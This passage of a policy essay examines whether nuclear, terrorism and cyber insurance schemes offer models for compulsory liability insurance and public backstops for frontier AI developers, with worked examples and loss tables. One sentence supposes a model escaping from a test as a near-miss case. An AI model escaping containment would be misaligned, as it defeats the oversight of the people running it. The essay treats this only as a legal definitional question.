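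The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended in 2003. By then the insurers had paid about $71 million, $42 million of it in compensation and $29 million in expenses. This was only half of the available cover, and the owners of other reactors paid nothing. The accident is good evidence that compulsory insurance can get money to people quickly when off-site damage is modest. The retrospective charge has never been tested, and an accident that needed it would involve far more claims.

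### The same bill for five AI developers

If five AI developers shared the $9.5 billion equally, each would owe $1.9 billion, 19 times the charge on a reactor. If each paid the nuclear maximum of $158 million, they would raise only $790 million. To provide $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion.

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand according to its prospectus, so it could afford either sum. For Cohere, $1.9 billion would be 19 years of revenue on the figures Trout used in 2025. Charging developers by size would solve that problem, because the largest companies would pay most of the bill. The scheme would also depend heavily on every member surviving. If the developer responsible for the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would owe about $2.4 billion each. In the nuclear scheme, the loss of one reactor raises everyone else's share by only about 1 per cent.

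NEIL, the reactor owners' mutual, can demand up to ten times a member's yearly premium after heavy losses, though it has never done so. To ensure that members can pay, it requires them to keep an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*. An AI scheme would need a similar rule, because a disaster could scare investors away from the whole industry just when developers had to pay. A start-up without a strong credit rating would then have to set aside cash as collateral, which deferring payment was supposed to avoid.

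### How the insurer sets its price

American Nuclear Insurers has data on so few losses that its underwriters, who decide whether to sell a policy and at what price, rely mainly on judgment. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, they compare reactors by type, use, power, location, containment and operating record. Power and location usually affect the price most, and the owner can do little to change either once the plant is built. For the operating record, underwriters compare each reactor's performance with that of all the others they insure, then give it a credit or an extra charge. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or 0.22 per cent of the $500 million limit.

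The insurers later correct part of the price. They put about three-quarters of each liability premium into a reserve that can be used only for claims and related expenses. After ten years they return some of it to policyholders, and the amount depends on the whole industry's claims. Owners got back 92 per cent of what they had paid into the reserve in 2008, but only about a fifth of what they had paid in 1989.

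The initial price is cautious, as a rough calculation shows. The average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025. At that rate, the 56 sites operating in 2020 would together pay $84 million a year, enough to cover a total loss of $500 million every six years if there were no other costs. The pool has never had a loss close to that size. From 1957 to 2018, its payments and expenses on every kind of nuclear liability policy came to about $522 million.

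AI insurers could copy this method by charging a high premium and returning much of it if there are few claims. Developers would then lose less money if insurers overestimated the risk. However, ten years with few claims would provide almost no evidence about the chance of a disaster that happens once in 500 years. Refunds would also depend on the whole industry's claims, so a careful company would receive no larger refund than a careless one.

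### Who made the reactors safer?

The pool employs engineers who visit plants, review unusual events and recommend ways to reduce the chance and size of a loss. Their findings also help underwriters set premiums, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*. These visits supplement inspections by the NRC and by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island so that nuclear companies could review one another's plants.

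INPO has power over its members. Trout recounts how it once forced out a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by taking unheeded warnings to the company's board and the NRC. Insurance adds to that power because NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO.

Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, credit INPO with a major part of the improvement in safety and reliability since 1979. They point out that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since then. Plants also broke down less. American reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010, though this measures efficiency and is only an indirect measure of safety.

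There is less evidence that the insurers improved safety. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, reports a relationship between nuclear insurance premiums and measures of safety. But the underwriters give credits to plants with good records, so safer plants would tend to pay less even if the insurer had no influence on how they were run. The effects of the three inspectors are hard to separate because every commercial plant answers to all of them, which leaves no uninsured or unreviewed reactors for comparison.

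The timing suggests that INPO and the regulator did more than liability insurance to improve safety, since the insurance pool was already more than twenty years old when the accident at Three Mile Island happened. The premiums are also small compared with the cost of an accident. If the insurer doubled the average premium for a plant with one reactor, the owner would pay another $1.1 million a year, whereas the cleanup cost nearly $1 billion. NEIL's membership rule seems to be a stronger incentive than the liability premium, because an owner that left INPO could lose insurance that the NRC requires it to have.

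### Trout's version for critical AI incidents

Trout (2024) proposes the nuclear system as a model for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the damage, the type of technical failure, the use of biological or other weapons, or harm to critical infrastructure. For these events, the developer would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. It would also be the only company that victims could sue, which would reduce litigation and mean that insurers would have to support one policy instead of several.

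The nuclear rules offer a precedent for treating the worst events differently. After an accident with severe consequences outside the plant, the pool's policy waives most of the usual legal defences. Victims have to show that radioactive material from the plant caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless. Trout's definition would be harder to apply because it includes near misses. If a model escaped from a test and did little damage, a court would have to decide how easily it could have done much more.

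Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. If the cap were set well above what the developer could pay, and insurance were compulsory, more money would then be at stake than under unlimited liability now. Trout also argues that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make companies do less work but would not make them more careful. This part of the argument depends on insurers or someone else supplying very large sums. A $500 million policy, the size used for nuclear plants, would cover 0.25 per cent of a $200 billion loss.

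Trout expects a nuclear-style pool to supervise developers better than ordinary insurers supervise their customers. Competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research that their rivals can use, but a single pool would keep the benefit of research it funded. Customers who dislike an insurer's advice can normally switch to another, but a developer could not if the pool were the only seller of compulsory cover. Trout therefore expects the insurers to study how accidents might happen, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules. To stop the pool from overcharging, the government could regulate its prices or encourage developers to form a mutual.

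These are good reasons to think a pool would avoid some familiar failures, but they do not show that it would inspect well. A monopoly is also less likely to lose customers to an insurer with better engineers. Judging by the nuclear record, the industry's peer reviewers deserve more credit than the pool, which had little of its own money at risk beyond the first few hundred million dollars. Trout presents insurance as an addition to regulation, and this evidence suggests that insurance would need regulation alongside it.

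### Friedman's plan to make rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the others should have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on American guaranty associations, through which insurance companies cover a failed insurer's obligations. Nuclear owners all pay the same charge for each reactor, whoever caused the accident. Friedman's preferred rule for avoiding moral hazard would instead require the responsible developer to use up all its own assets before the others paid.

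The developer in the earlier example is worth $10 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. If the disaster happened, the developer would lose its $10 billion and four rivals would share the remaining $90 billion, or $22.5 billion each. The $300 million safety measure that halves the risk would save the developer only $50 million in expected losses, so the developer would not buy it alone. But it would save each rival $112.5 million. If three of the rivals together contributed the missing $250 million, each of the three would come out ahead.

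The small number of AI companies is an advantage here, because five developers can bargain more easily than the operators of 95 reactors, although each developer would still like the others to pay. With 95 reactors, the same $450 million saving would come to less than $5 million for each of the other 94, and the operators of more than 50 of them would have to contribute before the measure was worth paying for. Friedman expects the developers to agree on safety practices, outside audits and shared safety tools, and suggests exempting such agreements from competition law in case the authorities treat them as collusion.

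Each rival's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman argues that this would reward safer companies with smaller bills. But these three measures all track scale, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe just as much as before unless the formula also included a reliable measure of care.

Friedman also has doubts about forcing the responsible company into bankruptcy. It might be close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might end up with a more reckless owner. Rivals could instead pay for damage above a fixed amount, perhaps as a loan to the company. If the company didn't have to repay them, deterrence would be weaker. If the developer in the example had to pay only the first $5 billion, its expected loss would fall from $100 million to $50 million.

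The plan doesn't require an insurer to supply the $90 billion, but the four rivals would need to have the money. A rival that could not pay its $22.5 billion share would also fail, and the remaining companies would have to cover that share. Any insurance the first developer carried would reduce the amount left for its rivals to pay, but a $2 billion policy would lower each rival's bill by only $500 million.

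### Where reactors and AI models differ

Nuclear insurance depends on a licensing system. An owner cannot lawfully run a large commercial reactor without the required cover, and the NRC has the staff and legal power to enforce that rule. The agency has also built risk models representing all 94 operating reactors, which estimate how equipment failures and human mistakes could combine to damage the core. In July 2026 it proposed the broadest changes to reactor licensing in decades, aiming to make the system more flexible (NRC, 2026). The United States has no comparable licence for training a frontier model, so an AI insurance mandate would also need a new way to find and stop uninsured developers.

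Reactors also change slowly. An underwriter can compare one with dozens of others that work on similar principles and have run for decades. Even so, new designs worried the regulator, the NRC, which advised Congress in 2021 to extend the Price-Anderson Act for only 10 years instead of the usual 20, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress extended it to 2065 anyway. Rispoli, an insurance broker, writes in *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* (2026) that the rules were developed around large conventional plants and that developers of smaller ones may struggle to get cover unless they involve insurers early. A frontier AI developer can replace its main model within a policy year, which leaves an underwriter much less time to learn how the old one behaves.

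Harm from a reactor accident centers on the plant, so underwriters look at how many people and how much property lie within a given distance, although Fukushima shows that the damage can still cost far more than the insurance covers. They cannot use distance in this way for an AI model that thousands of companies use. An accident at one nuclear site also leaves most other reactors able to earn money and pay the charge. If one attack worked against the models of several developers, the companies that were supposed to help pay would also have their own victims to compensate.

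Nuclear companies also had reason to police each other because governments could respond to one accident by closing every reactor and getting electricity from other sources. After Three Mile Island, the head of Detroit Edison told other utility executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banks, which have less to fear from a rival's recklessness because the economy cannot do without them. They add that regulated electricity revenues limited what a nuclear company could gain by taking risks, whereas an AI developer that cuts corners may win a much larger market. As more of the economy comes to depend on AI, developers may expect, as banks do, that governments would keep them running after a competitor's disaster. The pressure to police each other would then have to come from a legal duty to pay part of that competitor's bill, rather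 than from the threat of closure.

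## Terrorism cover after 2001 and the state as last insurer

Before 11 September 2001, American business insurance policies generally neither excluded terrorism nor priced it separately. This was silent cover, like much of the cover for AI losses today. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers bore about two-thirds of that, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Webel (2022), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, attributes 34 per cent of the losses to business interruption cover, 30 per cent to property and 23 per cent to liability.

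Reinsurers largely stopped covering terrorism within months of the September 11 attacks, because they had no public data or models to price it with. They could leave quickly because regulators generally do not control reinsurance contracts. This left insurers without reinsurance for another attack. Most needed permission from state regulators to exclude terrorism, and 45 states had approved a standard exclusion by early 2002. The insurers of AI developers would depend on reinsurers in the same way. After one very bad loss, reinsurers could withdraw well before a legislature could amend a mandate.

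### The building projects that stalled

Most lenders prefer or require borrowers to insure a property, so for about 14 months some builders faced something close to a mandate to buy terrorism cover that hardly any insurers sold. In September 2002 the Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group, reported that the shortage had stalled or cancelled $15.5 billion of projects in 17 states. That same month, the credit rating agency Moody's downgraded $4.5 billion of securities backed by commercial mortgages.

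Other evidence suggests that the damage was limited. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2002 that prestigious buildings were still in demand. In 2005 the Congressional Budget Office found that the federal programme that ended the shortage had little measurable effect on office construction, construction jobs or large banks' building loans. If the shortage had held back much construction, ending it should have produced a visible recovery, although the office warned that other economic changes could have hidden one. The Roundtable's survey came from an industry that wanted federal help, and it counted projects that might have gone ahead later.

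This is only weak reassurance about an AI mandate, because a developer could not waive a legal insurance requirement the way a lender could waive its own or accept less cover.

### How the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act divides a loss

Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which makes the federal government a reinsurer of terrorism losses. Insurers must offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on much the same terms as their cover for other losses. They can set their own price, within state rules. Customers can refuse the cover, whereas an AI mandate would require developers to buy insurance. The share of the broker Marsh's clients that bought terrorism cover rose from 27 per cent in 2003 to 58 per cent in 2005.

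After an attack, insurers pay their customers' claims and can then recover some of the money from the government on two conditions. The Treasury Secretary must certify the attack as terrorism, which requires at least $5 million of losses, and the industry's losses from certified attacks that year must exceed $200 million, a threshold called the trigger. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the eligible kinds of insurance. The government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest.

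Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums suffers $1 billion of losses in an attack that passes both tests. Its deductible is $200 million. The government pays 80 percent of the losses above that, or $640 million, and the insurer pays the other $160 million, so the insurer bears $360 million in all.

The government later recovers some of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies, a process called recoupment. When insurers' own payments are below a set amount, $58.7 billion in 2026, the Treasury must collect 140 per cent of what it spent below that level. If the $1 billion in the example were the whole industry's loss, the surcharge would have to raise $896 million, about 0.3 per cent of the $327 billion of eligible premiums in 2025. Businesses that had refused terrorism cover would pay the surcharge too. After larger attacks recoupment can become optional, and taxpayers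 may bear part of the cost permanently.

The scheme applies only to the first $100 billion of insured losses each year. Above that, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay, so businesses bear the rest. In one official scenario, an attack on nuclear plants released radioactive material and caused losses of more than $240 billion, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026).

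Federal payments can also require very large losses before they begin. If an attack spread its losses across all insurers in proportion to their premiums, their deductibles would add up to about $65 billion, and a repeat of the 2001 losses would trigger no federal payment. Real attacks hit some insurers much harder than others, so payments would probably begin at a lower total. But a failure in a widely used AI model could spread its losses more evenly than a bomb does.

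Because the government reimburses insurers only for what they pay, a public layer of this kind also has the exclusions of the private policies beneath it. Most policies other than workers' compensation exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological harm. Warshawsky's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program* proposes requiring insurers to offer cover for these attacks in every eligible kind of insurance. An AI backstop would have the same gap unless the mandate specified which harms private policies had to cover. The existing Act would not cover an AI accident either, because it applies only to certified attacks, which must involve someone trying to coerce the public or influence the government.

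### A three-year programme that Congress keeps renewing

Congress meant the programme to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built capacity. It has extended the programme four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and let it lapse for 12 days in January 2015. The current law expires at the end of 2027. On 8 December 2026 the House passed a Senate bill extending the programme until 2034 and sent the bill to President Trump to sign (Hemenway 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

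Insurers now carry more of the risk than at first. Congress later added a trigger, for example, and the 2015 extension lowered the government's share from 85 to 80 per cent. But few people expect insurers to carry all of it. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that insurers would probably limit their cover or leave some markets if the backstop ended. No attack has ever been certified, so the government has paid nothing and nobody knows how well the loss-sharing rules would work.

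After riots in American cities in the late 1960s, insurers pulled out of many urban areas, and Congress created an earlier federal reinsurance programme in 1968. Insurers paid the government a premium for this cover. Private reinsurers eventually returned, and the programme closed in 1985. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) that insurers pay nothing in advance under the terrorism programme. Private reinsurers can hardly compete with free cover. Riots may also have become easier to insure, so two programmes cannot prove that charging premiums allowed the earlier one to end, but they are a reason to charge for an AI backstop from the start.

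### Risks that insurers had never considered

Trout uses the 2001 attacks to distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. Insurers know about some risks, such as a reactor accident, but cannot measure them well. There are other risks they have not considered at all, as was the case with a terrorist attack on the scale of 2001 and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. In Trout's case studies, insurers priced the first kind fairly well, but the second kind caused ruinous losses and led insurers to withdraw cover suddenly. Once insurers had started to think about a risk, even rough models helped them price and limit it. Governments had not foreseen these events either, so Trout does not regard the failures as unique to insurance.

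The terrorism case supports only part of this argument. By October 2001 every insurer knew about the risk, and most still tried to stop covering it. They resumed coverage under a law that required them to sell it and gave them free federal reinsurance. No attack on the scale of 2001 has tested their prices since. Excluding captives, insurers earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, little more than the cost of the 2001 attacks. That is plenty if such an attack happens once in 50 years, but far too little if it happens once in ten, unless the government's share of the losses makes up the difference. Going 23 years without one would be unsurprising at the first rate and has only about a 9 per cent chance at the second, but terrorists change their methods, so the past rate may not hold.

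Insurers have noticed AI before suffering a catastrophic loss from it, as their new exclusions show. In that respect, they are closer to their position on terrorism in 2002 than in 2000. They may still overlook the particular way a model could cause a disaster.

To find such gaps, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail each year and asks insurers to estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, use malware to disable a large cloud provider. Insurers work out what they would pay under their deductibles, what they would pay above them and what the government would owe. All but the smallest insurers must take part. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI disasters, noting that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

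Such an exercise could show an insurer that its policies for a developer, a hospital and a bank would all pay out together. It would be much less useful for setting the premium, because a scenario gives the size of a loss but not its probability. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global, with one failure setting off others, which would make it much harder to describe than an attack on one group of buildings.

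### Two public layers for AI

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes three tiers of cover. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rare, extreme ones. Unlike a scheme modelled on nuclear power, this would not require about five developers to raise tens of billions of dollars after a disaster. Stetler would use the conditions for joining to influence developers' safety practices, and the government could refuse to cover a developer that did not meet those conditions.

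Under Trout's 2024 plan, developers would pay a compulsory fee directly to the state for large training runs. In return, they would get a government indemnity, a promise to pay for disasters that private insurers will not cover. The fee would depend on each run's "effective compute", the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and experts would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey, perhaps yearly. On the simplest formula, if the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000 for a run of a certain size, the fee would be $100 million.

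The experts would include the developers, who know most about their models but would pay less if the estimates were low. The government could not wait to see who was right, because an event estimated at 1 in 10,000 will probably not happen even if the estimate is wrong. Trout proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the other experts will answer. Experts earn money if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

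Suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether the chance of disaster from a training run is high or low. In their own work, 60 of them have seen a model behave dangerously and 40 have not. People tend to treat their own experience as a clue to what others have seen, so the 60 predict that half the group will answer "high", while the 40 predict that only a third will. The geometric mean of their predictions is about 43 per cent for "high" and 56 per cent for "low".

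If everyone is honest, 60 per cent answer "high" and 40 per cent answer "low". Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

- "high" scores ln(0.60 / 0.43), or about 0.34;
- "low" scores ln(0.40 / 0.56), or about –0.34.

At $10,000 a point, everyone who answered "high" gains about $3,400 and everyone who answered "low" loses about the same. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

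The experts do not know these results when they answer, but honesty still gives them the best expected payment if each expects most of the others to be honest. Those who have seen the danger expect half the group to answer "high" and colleagues without that experience to predict a lower figure, so they expect "high" to be surprisingly common. The other 40 expect two-thirds of the group to answer "low" and some colleagues to predict a smaller share, so they expect "low" to be surprisingly common. They lose money here only because the danger was more widespread than they had reason to believe.

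A developer facing a $100 million bill would not risk a higher fee for a payment of $3,400. Trout suggests much larger payments, or leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Leaving them out removes the developer's reason to understate the risk, but also gives it a reason to overstate the risk, since high estimates raise its rivals' fees. Trout would therefore have independent experts make up the vast majority of the respondents. Trout would also fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. Because respondents have to predict the answers from their private knowledge, Trout would ban developers from polling experts themselves just before the survey.

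Honest answers can still produce a poor price. Suppose half the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the other half at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average gives a fee of $505 million, while the geometric mean gives $100 million. The scoring method reveals what experts believe but doesn't show which group is right. It also covers only the disasters that the agency thinks to ask about, so an honest survey in August 2001 could have missed the September 11 attacks if nobody had put such an attack on the list.

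### Free cover and priced cover

The main objection to a public backstop is that it subsidises the risk. This matters more for AI than for terrorism because AI developers make the decisions that create the danger. An office owner with cheap terrorism cover may spend less on guards or build in a more exposed place, but does not cause the attack.

Suppose the $10 billion developer from the earlier example again has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. It must buy $2 billion of private insurance at a price that matches its risk, and the government pays for everything above that. The $300 million safety measure would still halve the chance of disaster.

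| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost | Saving from the safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance; the developer can lose its $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Free public layer above $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| Public layer with a fee that follows the developer's own risk | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Public layer with a fee that follows the average risk of five similar developers | $1 billion | $108 million |

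Free state cover is worse than no insurance, because the state takes on a loss the developer would otherwise have faced. Recouping the money as the terrorism programme does would repay the Treasury but do little for incentives, since a surcharge on all commercial policies falls on businesses that had nothing to do with the disaster. If the state instead charges a fee that reflects the developer's own risk, the developer buys the safety measure. The fee works like a pollution tax, which makes a factory pay for the damage it does to others.

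Trout's fee is closer to the last row of the table. A survey about the danger of models trained with a certain amount of computing power produces one estimate for all of them. If one of five equally risky developers halves its risk, the average falls by only a tenth. Trout criticises the nuclear indemnity fees on similar grounds, because the government based them on a reactor's power, which gave its owner no reason to run it more carefully. To avoid this, the survey would have to ask about each developer separately, and the experts would need to know enough about each developer's precautions to answer.

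Shared safety research fits the scheme better, because it can reduce every developer's risk. Trout would use some of the fees to match developers' contributions to such research, with more public money for projects that several developers support. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each gave $12 million, the project would receive $300 million, of which $240 million would be public money. If one developer gave the same $60 million alone, the government would add nothing. Developers could exploit this formula by secretly funding one another's projects, so the scheme would need rules against secret funding.

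Companies can also exploit a public layer through captives. Under the terrorism programme, an insurer's deductible depends on its premiums, which favours a captive with a small premium and a large policy. If a captive collected $10 million in premiums from its parent and then owed it $1 billion after a certified attack with losses above the programme's trigger, its deductible would be only $2 million, and the government would pay about $798 million. Warshawsky, a former Treasury official, wants special rules to stop captives from exploiting the programme. An AI backstop with the same formula would give developers the same incentive.

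Trout answers the subsidy objection by arguing that governments already provide an unwritten backstop, because they cannot credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry fail. Developers now pay nothing for that protection, and a compulsory fee would at least charge them for some of it. This is a good argument for a priced indemnity, but not for free reinsurance, which would make the backstop more reliable without charging anyone for it.

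Requiring the state to sell the indemnity also prevents a shortage of private cover from becoming a de facto ban. The fee could still stop a worthwhile project, however. If the government overestimated the risk tenfold and charged $1 billion instead of $100 million, a developer would abandon a $400 million project that was worth pursuing.

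## Cyber insurance: pricing a software risk that keeps changing

Cyber insurers already set yearly premiums for a software risk that changes faster than anyone can collect data about it. A cyber policy typically covers a company's recovery costs and lost profits after an attack or outage, and the damages the company owes over a data breach. As with AI, one flaw in a widely used product can harm thousands of policyholders at once, and criminals change their methods when defences improve. The record of cyber insurance is therefore the closest available test of whether insurers could set premiums for AI developers.

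### How an underwriter prices a hacking risk

Cyber insurers usually assess a company through a long questionnaire. The company reports its safeguards, such as whether it encrypts its data or requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, like a code sent to a phone). Schwarcz and Wolff object that the answers often omit how the company has set up these safeguards. A firm can truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication while an old administrator account still opens with a password alone. Since insurers cannot reliably tell careful clients from careless ones, most premiums depend on the client's revenue or industry.

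Insurers' tools have recently improved. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that insurers now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They also agree on some controls that a client must have, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that watches individual computers for signs of an intruder. An insurer can require a control just by knowing that it helps, but would need to know how much it helps to offer a fair discount.

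Insurers judge their prices by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Trout puts the usual target at 40 to 60 per cent. A ratio above 90 per cent means premiums were too low or claims unexpectedly high, and one below 40 per cent suggests the insurer is charging too much.

### The record since 2017

The 2017 US loss ratio below comes from Trout. *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022* (Ayers, 2023) is the source for the next two years, and the figures for the last two come from the rating agency AM Best, as reported by Reinsurance News.

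| Year | Loss ratio | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4 per cent | The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks; premiums stayed stable |
| 2021 | 67 per cent | Ransomware claims; premium income rose 75 per cent |
| 2022 | 45 per cent | Premium income rose another 50 per cent |
| 2024 | 48.7 per cent | The CrowdStrike outage; premium income fell slightly |
| 2025 | 53 per cent | More claims, while prices kept falling |

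Trout concludes that insurers have priced large cyber incidents fairly well. WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread worldwide in 2017, caused insured losses of $60 million and $3 billion respectively, yet the American loss ratio fell that year.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. American cyber insurers did well in 2017 largely because they did not have to pay for most of NotPetya's damage. Even in 2019, US insurers collected only $2.25 billion in cyber premiums, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. At a loss ratio of 32.4 per cent, losses on that sum would be about $730 million, so most of NotPetya's $3 billion must have fallen on other kinds of policy or on insurers elsewhere. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion on its property insurance.

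The insurers that did pay had been providing silent cover, as many now do for AI. In 2019 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its members to state clearly whether each policy covered cyber losses, and the industry took several years to rewrite its contracts. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* suggests that the same remedy may not work as well for AI, which is harder to separate from the rest of a policyholder's business.

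Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised cyber insurers. Claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. In 2021 the number of American policies fell by 7 per cent while premium income rose by 75 per cent, so the average policy went from about $690 to $1,290. The loss ratio still fell only modestly, according to AM Best's *Best’s Market Segment Report* (2022), and insurers needed another year of large increases to restore their margins.

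Trout attributes this episode to COVID-19, because the sudden move to remote work left many companies badly protected, and so treats it as a failure to foresee a pandemic rather than a failure to price cyber risk. But an insurer has to pay the claims in either case. Cyber insurers recovered because ransomware produced a steady flow of medium-sized claims, which showed them within months that their prices were too low, and because they could change those prices at the next yearly renewal. An insurer covering rare AI catastrophes would not get that early evidence of underpricing.

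The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion but did not lead to substantial price rises. Loss ratios varied widely around the average that year, from 9 to 96 per cent among the 20 largest American cyber insurers. The official figures also leave out many of the biggest companies, which have moved some or all of their cyber risk into captives, according to an AM Best director quoted in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*. Frontier developers resemble those companies more than they resemble the typical policyholder.

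### The catastrophe that has not happened

No cyberattack has yet caused a loss that could ruin insurers. The estimates of such a loss that Trout collected range from $23.8 billion to $1.1 trillion, and much of the spread comes from differing definitions. The lowest figure counts insured losses in the United States, while the highest counts all damage to the American economy over five years, including slower growth. Trout thinks the estimates might differ by no more than a factor of ten if they all measured the same thing.

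In 2023 the cyber insurer Coalition estimated that a cyber event would cause $30 billion of insured losses in the United States about once in 250 years. That is ten times the insured loss from NotPetya and three times the cyber premiums collected in the United States that year. If that estimate is right, insurers would have a 92 per cent chance of avoiding such a loss in any 20-year period, so two profitable decades are almost no evidence that premiums are high enough to cover one.

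Insurers also avoid covering much of this risk. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurance is profitable partly because policies contain exclusions and set lower limits for catastrophic events. Cyber insurers have shown they can price frequent losses and correct their mistakes, but a mandate for frontier AI would require them to cover the losses they now exclude.

### More attacks and cheaper cover in 2026

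Attackers' use of AI became a new test for cyber insurers in 2026. Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). A Marsh executive attributed a significant number of the incidents to AI. In Japan, Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber claim notices in October, as Sano (2026) reported in *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers*. Some security firms that help companies after a break-in had to turn victims away, according to Satter (2026) in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*.

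AM Best found that cyber insurance prices were still falling early in the year, even though the 2025 loss ratio was the highest since the ransomware surge and third-party claims were up 30 per cent (Insurance Journal, *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*, 2026). By December, American rates had stopped falling after 13 quarters of decline, and the rating agency S&P thought they might rise in the second half of 2027 (Rosanes, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*, 2026).

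Insurers may be right to wait, because more incidents do not always mean much larger payouts. Tokio Marine expected its losses for the year to stay within its plan. But Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) reports that AM Best also gives a less comforting explanation: many insurers with spare capital were competing for the same clients. Such competition can make cover cheaper even while the risk grows.

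The companies that buy cyber insurance are mostly the potential victims of attacks. If AI makes hacking easier and cyber insurance more expensive, hospitals and banks pay more, while the developer whose model helped the attackers pays nothing extra. A mandate would make the developer pay part of that increase if the law also made the developer liable.

### Schwarcz and Wolff: insurers did not make companies safer

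Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers neither measured their clients' security well nor did much to improve it. For years American companies had to disclose breaches of personal data but could keep most other attacks secret, so early policies covered little except data breaches. Insurers gradually built their own claims records, but attackers changed their methods, so old claims became a poor guide to new ones.

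Competition made inspections shallower. A client that disliked intrusive questions could go to an insurer with a shorter form, so many insurers kept using questionnaires even though better methods existed. As a result, companies that spent heavily on security often got no discount for it. Insurers also didn't always learn from their own claims which controls worked. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because the victim's opponents might use the record in court.

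Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of this to be harder with AI. A company hit by malicious software may never find out that an AI model wrote it, so the loss would not be recorded as AI harm. Few insurers employ people who could examine a frontier model. AI specialists also agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing, whereas security specialists at least recommend some of the same basic controls. Self-driving cars are an exception, because their crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count.

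Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require companies to report incidents, and they think cyber insurers would know far more today if governments had done so 20 years ago. CSIS similarly finds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to check what clients were doing. It proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one where pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems.

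Part of this criticism applies less to frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and their premiums would be much larger. American insurers had 4.4 million cyber policies in force in 2024, with an average premium of about $1,600, which would not pay for a day of an expert's time. A premium of $170 million, the figure worked out below for a $2 billion policy, could pay for a permanent team of engineers. But the team would still lack agreed safety measures to check for, and a developer could still choose an insurer that asked fewer questions, unless only one insurer sold the cover.

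### Trout's case for crude prices

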